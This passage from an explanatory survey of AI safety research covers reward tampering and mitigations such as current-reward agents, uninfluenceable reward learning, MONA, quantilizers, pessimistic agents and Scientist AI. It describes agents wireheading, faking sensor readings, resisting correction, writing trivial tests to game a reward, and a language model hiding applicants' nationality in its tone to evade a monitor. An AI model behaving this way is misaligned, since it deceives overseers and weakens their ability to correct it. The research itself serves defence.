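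An agent that preserves its reward function guards against accidental changes to a good one, but it also resists its designers' attempts to fix a bad one. The agent that ignores changes accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. It also wouldn't protect the user's ability to correct it later. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm, may plan for them.

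In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report a small experiment on another version of the grid, in which the agent can push around the words that define its reward. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and collect rocks. The current-reward agent earned less observed reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. Its rule was correct from the start, so the experiment tested whether the agent would tamper, not whether it would accept correction.

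### Learning the reward without steering the lesson

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. Some designers instead have the agent learn what its goal is, so that it can plan ahead without resisting correction. The danger is that the agent will influence what it learns so that it ends up with whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its reward function. A career in banking is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and one in medicine is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process,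 the agent's policy doesn't affect the average of the reward functions it might end up with.

They prove that in any riggable process, perhaps after a relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy incurs a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though it would score higher under either function alone by asking the father. This cannot happen in an unriggable process.

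An agent can still have a reason to tamper with an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess agent that is assigned white or black by a coin toss and rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

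A stronger condition rules this out. In an *uninfluenceable* process, facts about the environment settle the reward function, and the agent only discovers them. If $\mu$ stands for a possible environment and $h$ for the agent's complete history,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The child's questions are of this kind if its parents always agree, since it then learns the same thing from either. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards.

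Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward itself, which it does not know and has to infer from the user's data $D$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_*)\Big], \qquad P(\Theta_* \mid D) \propto P(\Theta_*)\, P(D \mid \Theta_*).$$

The agent cannot change $\Theta_*$, which represents what the designers really want. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user is trustworthy, and then gathers diamonds. If assumptions like the previous three hold for the user's data, its only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative. This can still cause harm, for instance if the agent forces the user to answer questions.

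The other design gives the agent a *counterfactual* reward function, the one it would have had if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward people would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent can write its own message and put it in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from it. The objective is

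$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde{\Theta}_t)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{\Theta}_t$ is the reward function that would have been in force under the safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds without needing to visit the user. If it were unsure what the user would have done, it would have a reason to find out.

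Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. A banker gets a reward of 10 for collecting the money, a doctor gets 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career in the first answer it hears and stays undecided if it does not ask. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would have given, which the experimenters treat as correct.

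| What the agent knows in advance | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, but on an unknown answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes steps walking to its mother for an answer it already knows. In the second, it refuses to ask because it values the money at half of 10 while it is undecided, and it knows that an answer would end this. In the third, it asks its father because he is nearer.

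Uninfluenceable learning is less open to correction than it may appear. A counterfactual agent will ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy, for example because only the agent's actual behaviour revealed the problem. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise: the agent learns about its goal in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

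### Tampering with what the reward function sees

These designs protect the reward function, but an agent can still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They also describe a grid in which the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can add fake ones to that view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fakes and goes to the goal area.

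One remedy is for the agent to maximise what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and a film of happy dogs would not change his view of how they are. His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment. It then computes the utility of a history $h$ from the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible:

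$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

In one of his two examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. While it watches the bit, it guesses right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it covers its sensor with a false picture, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. An agent that only had to match what its sensor displayed could fake a match at every step and average 1.

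Hibbard's agent protects its senses because it needs fresh information, so it loses this reason in a world that it can predict without observing. He shows that the method works in two examples but does not prove that it works for a whole class of agents. The agent also needs an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that an agent with a poor model, such as one that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has more immediate problems than wireheading.

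The main difficulty is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, such as the name, description and photographs of a person whose health it should protect, and having it find the matching part of its model. In Cohen's example, designers would have to specify the magic box precisely enough that the agent did not choose the camera's picture of the box instead. If they could, the argument that the agent must infer its goal from its rewards would no longer apply. But the specification may match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing.

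Everitt and colleagues develop the idea into *belief-based* rewards, which are calculated from the agent's internal summary of its beliefs. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view again by trying to add a fifth fake. An agent that predicts its future observations therefore has a reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, and the reward function can use that information.

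The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident of one possibility, which its predictive model records as $(0.9, 0.1)$. After an update, the model might record the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$, and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such updates may resist improvements to its model, while one that ignores them has no reason to interfere. Even with a stable model, the agent could seek out beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

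Everitt and colleagues also consider *history-based* rewards, which depend on everything the agent has done and seen. Such a function could give reward only if the agent moves up once, moves right once and stops, which delivers the diamond in their example. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that encourages that policy, but designers who knew the policy could program it directly. And if the agent can replace the reward function, the original no longer determines whether the agent is rewarded.

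### Refusing evidence that is too good

An agent that learns its goal from its rewards can also tamper with those rewards, and so with its evidence about the goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess agent that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It can move to a neutral position or lose the game, and it can lock its reward sensor at any value.

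| | Probability | Utility of neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

An unrestricted agent loses the game and fixes its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ gives a utility of 1 for losing, so the agent concludes that $u_2$ is correct and counts the loss as worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, in general, such an agent values its actions exactly as a standard reward-maximiser does, so learning from reward does not by itself prevent wireheading.

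Their remedy, value reinforcement learning, compares two predictions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, given its beliefs about the candidates. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. If it loses with the sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but the probability that losing really has a utility of 1 is only 1/3. The rule therefore forbids this action. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed but has an expected utility of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

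Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent's objective reduces to expected utility under its present beliefs:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the objective, so the agent gains nothing by faking it, though it can still learn from the reward it receives. The designers do not have to list the actions that count as wireheading. The rule still allows some faults, such as the agent fixing its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because both candidates predict 0 there. The agent would gain nothing by doing this but could do it by accident.

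In a toy experiment with twenty states, a standard agent always chose a state with its sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. However, the theory covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree exactly whenever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter leave open how close an approximation would have to be. The utility functions under consideration must also not reward delusion. If one of them assigns high utility to whatever the sensor reports, an agent that optimises the state of the world may still tamper with its sensor, because the sensor is part of that state.

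### What designers still have to supply

In direct learning, much of the difficulty moves to specifying the likelihood, $P(D \mid \Theta_*)$, which describes what data a user would provide for each possible goal. The agent cannot learn the likelihood from experience, because it never observes the intended reward to check its guesses against. Suppose the agent considers rocks and diamonds equally probable, and the user says "diamonds". If the likelihood is set so that users name their real preference nine times in ten, the agent becomes 90 per cent confident of diamonds. If it is set so that users answer at random, the agent stays at 50 per cent and ignores the user's correction.

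A common assumption is that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals. This does not cover data that the agent has corrupted, and whether behaviour can reveal preferences at all is a separate problem. The counterfactual design does not need this assumption if the agent can learn how users actually change its reward function, and if they would change it the same way under the safe policy. But it still needs a safe policy, and predicting what would have happened under that policy can take a lot of computing power.

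None of these designs guarantees a good reward either. An agent that faithfully preserves a reward for rocks has not tampered with anything.

The proofs also concern agents that choose actions by maximising a stated objective, which a trained network may not do. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think designers could convert most model-based algorithms to the current-reward objective fairly easily, but model-free ones may be harder. This gap is serious because arguments about reward-seeking in language models mostly concern model-free training.

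*MONA* (2025) applies the path rule to a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning can give an agent a reason to control every later state and reward. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which removes the paths through later steps. Disabling a sensor now to collect reward later therefore earns no extra credit in training unless the overseer approves of it. But the action can still affect the approval for the current step, so the agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer.

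## Limiting how far and how hard the agent optimises

*MONA* leaves a flawed reward in place but makes the agent worse at exploiting it. Other methods with the same aim have the agent pick at random among good actions, plan for the worst case, or stay close to what a person would do. All these methods reduce performance somewhat, so a developer competing with others has a reason to leave them out.

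### Counting only near rewards

A *myopic* agent counts only the reward for its next action, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, so it has no reason to test whether it can control its reward. But it would be useless at most jobs, since the early steps of a good plan often earn nothing. MONA therefore picks the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided the overseer can see the point of each step.

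Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, an agent on a grid earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 30, the returns would be 0.9 and 1.7. An ordinary agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera brought neither immediate reward nor approval.

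In another setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. The more of those tests the program passed, the more reward the model received. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the task. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and this instruction may have affected what it learned.

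In the last setting, Gemini rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

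These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the agent learned to use its tone to signal nationality to the copy. The overseer must therefore judge whether a plan looks good before seeing how it turns out.

MONA rules out plans that no overseer would understand. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to find that move. Such an agent could still surpass people, because recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one.

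MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could have hard-coded the expected outputs. Designers have to keep each step small enough that they can judge it and it cannot do serious damage, which may severely restrict a superhuman agent. MONA does not remove goals that the model acquired in some other way, either.

In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, preferring better monitoring. Competing developers would probably drop MONA wherever success is easy to measure, as in trading, because ordinary training would earn them more. In jobs like the programming task, developers who test their products thoroughly would have a commercial reason to keep it.

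### Choosing at random among good actions

A myopic agent can still do great harm in a single step if it always picks the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the better actions.

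A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ that its designers trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and samples from that part in the original proportions. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which the designers need not know. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

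$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

If a person in the agent's place would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in ten thousand.

For example, take a million equally likely actions with proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that the one with the highest score is catastrophic:

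| $q$ | Average proxy score | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 (maximiser) | 1 | certain |

Here the quantilizer gets most of the benefit for little risk. It does much worse when the best actions are rare. Best-of-$n$ sampling obeys the same bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so a 0.01-quantilizer is roughly as capable as a person who gets a hundred tries and keeps the best. If a person would produce the desired invention once in a billion tries, $q$ must be about one in a billion, and the bound is then too loose to limit a one-in-a-million risk.

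The same reasoning can protect against faulty reward sensors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. If one state in a hundred has a corrupt reward, the threshold is $1 - \sqrt{0.01} = 0.9$. The agent does well if genuine high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. However, a powerful agent could do irreversible damage while exploring every state.

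The bound on harm does not guarantee good performance if the proxy leaves out large benefits as well as harms. Suppose people's ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects that the proxy misses, and these effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer could keep the bad actions and discard the good ones. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a performance guarantee.

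Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one task, the agent was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so the maximiser made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true score in all three tasks. Compared with imitation, the strictest quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the only one for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers.

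Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If an agent quantilizes three linked choices separately with $q = 0.01$, a harmful combination can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely. Applying $q$ to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then does only about as well as if it picked the best of a hundred sampled plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, assuming that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption fails when the harm comes from the combination of steps. For example, a trading agent could encode a harmful program in a series of individually normal trades, which another computer could record and run.

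*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from, and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI's answer to the second problem is that a quantilizer will avoid handing over to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But AI developers build maximisers as part of their work, so handing over to one might not be bizarre under a distribution copied from their behaviour.

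Competition would probably weaken this safeguard gradually, even if no one abandoned it. Each reduction in $q$ raises the measured score. It also raises the risk, but this stays hidden before a failure, which *Embedded Agency* warns could happen all at once.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the maximiser but make it assume the worst. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy that does best in whichever of those models is worst for it:

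$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

This changes the decision of the agent with the magic box and the camera. With 1,000 steps left, its options are worth the following:

| Plan | Reward follows the box | Reward follows the camera | Worst case |
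|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Test for five steps, then use the result | 597 | 995 | 597 |
| Cover the box for good | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

An ordinary agent runs the test once it gives the camera model a probability above 0.0075. The pessimist considers only the worst case, so it works honestly as long as it keeps both models. With $\beta = 0.95$, it keeps both if each has a probability of at least 5 per cent. If the camera model falls below that, the pessimist drops it and still works honestly, but if the box model falls below it, the pessimist drops that model and covers the box.

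Designers therefore need a $\beta$ close to 1 and an agent that never encounters strong evidence against the box model. Cohen and Hutter present their version of this argument as informal and do not claim that it is conclusive.

They do prove a broader result about events that have never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true model of the world and $E$ some event, such as the agent seizing its reward. Now consider a model $\mu_E$ that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no experience can count against $\mu_E$ without counting equally against $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, and any plan that causes $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

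$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability the agent gives $\mu_E$ at the start. If that is one in ten thousand and $\beta = 0.999999$, the risk is at most 1 per cent. Designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But a complicated event has a small $w(\mu_E)$, so any fixed $\beta$ protects only against events that are simple enough.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person. The agent asks the mentor to act when its own worst case is zero reward, or when it thinks the mentor might do much better. In the long run, it asks less and less often and performs at least as well as the mentor, and it can do better. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, even though heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

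The protection does not distinguish good events from bad ones. An agent that avoids causing the first catastrophe may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. Nobody can run the full agent, because it reasons over far too many models, and the proofs do not establish how long it needs to catch up with its mentor. A company that sells new discoveries would have a strong incentive to lower $\beta$ or switch to an agent that explores.

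### Staying close to an imitator

Designers could also train a system only to predict what a person would do next, then have it take the predicted action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that such a system can pick up people's goals along with their skills, including deception and self-preservation. Because it learns from a vast range of writers, its situation may lead it to act like a malicious one. It may also surpass human abilities, since it can combine more knowledge than any person has and run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly.

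Developers usually want more than imitation, so they train the imitator further on a reward and penalise it for moving away from its starting policy. As Kwa and colleagues showed, this penalty can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a separate problem, which arises because the penalty measures distance from a prediction of the trusted person's behaviour rather than from their actual behaviour.

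Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the predictor has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action every time has infinite KL divergence from the person, but only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the predictor.

Their theorem extends this to an agent's whole lifetime. It assumes an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is another in which the person behaves the same way until event $E$ happens, then maximises reward. If $E$ has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The second is $\Delta$ bits longer, so its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first one's. Once $E$ happens, the agent can therefore switch to maximising reward for a total penalty of about $\Delta$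 bits. If $\Delta$ is 200 and the agent takes a million more actions, the penalty averages 0.0002 bits per action.

More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. Another played a teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning, earning more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward, and silence left room for more replies.

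The teacher used most of its divergence allowance to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little more. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that small a share of real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained teacher over the one with a 20-nat allowance in 88.7 per cent of cases. Longer conversations with the same allowance contained at least as large a share of empty replies.

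This supports only part of the theory. The theorem requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Silence was simple and well rewarded, but it was not simple for that reason. The experiment does show that, even with a limit on divergence, an agent can settle into a behaviour that the predictor should have considered very unlikely.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a pessimistic one. It considers several plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

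| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Send the message | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.1 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.9, so the system asks for help with probability 0.1. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does, so a penalty for departing from the predictor is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the person. The probability of asking for help falls to zero over time.

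No practical version of this predictor existed in 2024. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible. Competitors are unlikely to abandon penalties altogether, because they also make training more stable. Competitors have more reason to loosen the limit, or to avoid a version that often stops to ask a person.

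### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose building a system that has no goals to limit. Their *Scientist AI* would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available observations and assigns each a probability. Its inference machine combines these theories to estimate $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a possible answer $Y$ given a question $X$.

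They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very little ability to act and no goals. Each question has one correct probability given the world model, so an ideal system could not choose its answers to influence events. More computing power should bring a real system closer to that ideal, whereas it makes a reward-maximiser better at exploiting its reward. However, the answers are approximations until training reaches the ideal, and preventing goals from emerging in the network is part of the research plan.

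Unlike a language model, the design separates what is true from what people say. It would treat the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, as a published election forecast might. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence.

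A Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, or serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. As a first step, its proposers plan to build such a guardrail by adapting an existing frontier model. The guardrail would slow the agent down and sometimes block harmless actions. If developers also trained the agent to get its actions approved, it could learn to find dangerous actions that the guardrail wrongly judges safe. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics.

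The obvious objection is that users will turn the predictor into an agent. They need only ask which action is most likely to achieve their goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. If $h_t$ is the record so far, this loop chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a P(\text{goal achieved} \mid h_t, a),$$

which makes it a planner, and the better the predictor, the better the planner. If the goal is a high number in some computer's memory, the loop has the same reason to seize that memory as any other reward-maximiser.

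Bengio and colleagues accept that people could connect the predictor to a goal for military or economic gain, and that this could lead to a loss of human control. They would rely on guardrails, secure access and the law to prevent it. They also expect competition between companies and countries to favour more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only solution. The predictor might make an agreement easier to reach by providing many of AI's benefits more safely, but anyone who broke the agreement could still gain an advantage by giving the predictor a goal.

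## Learning the right utility function from observation

Limiting an agent makes a wrong goal less dangerous but does not correct the goal. Some designers would prefer an agent that starts out unsure of its goal and learns it from evidence. Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, he argued that an agent that only maximises reward can end up far from what people value, and that designers should instead give it a pool of possible utility functions.

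### A pool of utility functions

Dewey's agent resembles AIXI, but it has no reward channel. Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, from its start to its end. The agent follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Here $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the history $h$ if it follows $\pi$, $U(h)$ is the score the candidate utility function $U$ gives that history, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right candidate, given $h$.

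The last term depends on the whole history, including things the agent has yet to learn. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the person wants the sandwich at home. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, delivering to the wrong place is worth 0, and calling ahead subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to the person's home is worth 0.7. Calling first is worth 0.9, because the drone judges each delivery by what it will know after the call. If it judged every future by its present beliefs, it would still rate home delivery at 0.7 after hearing "at work", so it would never call.

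Designers fix the rule $P(U \mid h)$ in advance, and it determines which observations count as evidence about the goal. Overwriting the memory that stores the agent's beliefs does not change this rule, so judging the future by its later beliefs does not give the agent a reason to tamper with them. The agent may still be able to influence what it observes. Armstrong (2015) tries to solve this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*.

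Designers therefore have to supply a method of prediction, a pool of utility functions and a rule that connects evidence to those functions. The agent can't learn the right function if the pool leaves it out, and it becomes confident of the wrong goal if the rule connects evidence to the wrong functions. The rule also determines whether uncertainty about the goal gives the agent a reason to defer to people. Most of the difficulty lies in writing this rule, which the formula doesn't specify.

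### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Designers can choose a reward function by treating people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind someone's actions from a record of their situations and choices, which contains no rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots and an economist who watches workers choose between job offers. Designers infer a reward, rather than copying the behaviour directly, so that the agent can do better than the person or act sensibly in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

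The inference needs a behavioural model. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing perfectly afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the models on which most IRL algorithms rely:

- *Optimality*: the person takes only actions with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the person takes better actions more often, with $P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$.
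- *Maximum causal entropy*: the person maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_t + \alpha H_t)\big]$, where the entropy $H_t$ measures how unpredictable the choice at step $t$ is.

In the Boltzmann model, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one option is worth 3 and another 2, the person picks the first 73 per cent of the time for $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent of the time for $\beta = 3$. An algorithm uses the same model to infer values from choices. If it assumes $\beta = 1$ and sees the person pick one option 73 per cent of the time, it infers that this option is worth 1 more than the other.

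The entropy model gives the same formula as Boltzmann rationality for a single choice, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The two differ in longer tasks because a Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if all their later choices will be perfect, while the entropy model includes the bonus for unpredictability in those later choices.

Economists had worked for decades on what turned out to be the same model. They attributed variation in choices to passing tastes that the observer cannot see, rather than to a bonus for unpredictability. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, both explanations predict identical behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone which one is correct.

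### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right, more than one reward function fits what the person does. One source of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R_{\text{shaped}}(s \to s') = R_{\text{original}}(s \to s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s').$$

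Suppose a person moves between a desk and a garden, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(\text{desk}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{garden}) = 10$:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the garden | −1 | 8 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 0 |
| Walk back to the desk | 0 | −10 |

According to the original reward, the person likes the garden and finds the walk tiresome. According to the shaped reward, they love the walk, get nothing from the garden and dread going back inside. Yet someone at the desk who goes out and stays out earns a return of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ under the first and $8 + 0 = 8$ under the second. The two always agree in this way because the added terms cancel from one step to the next:

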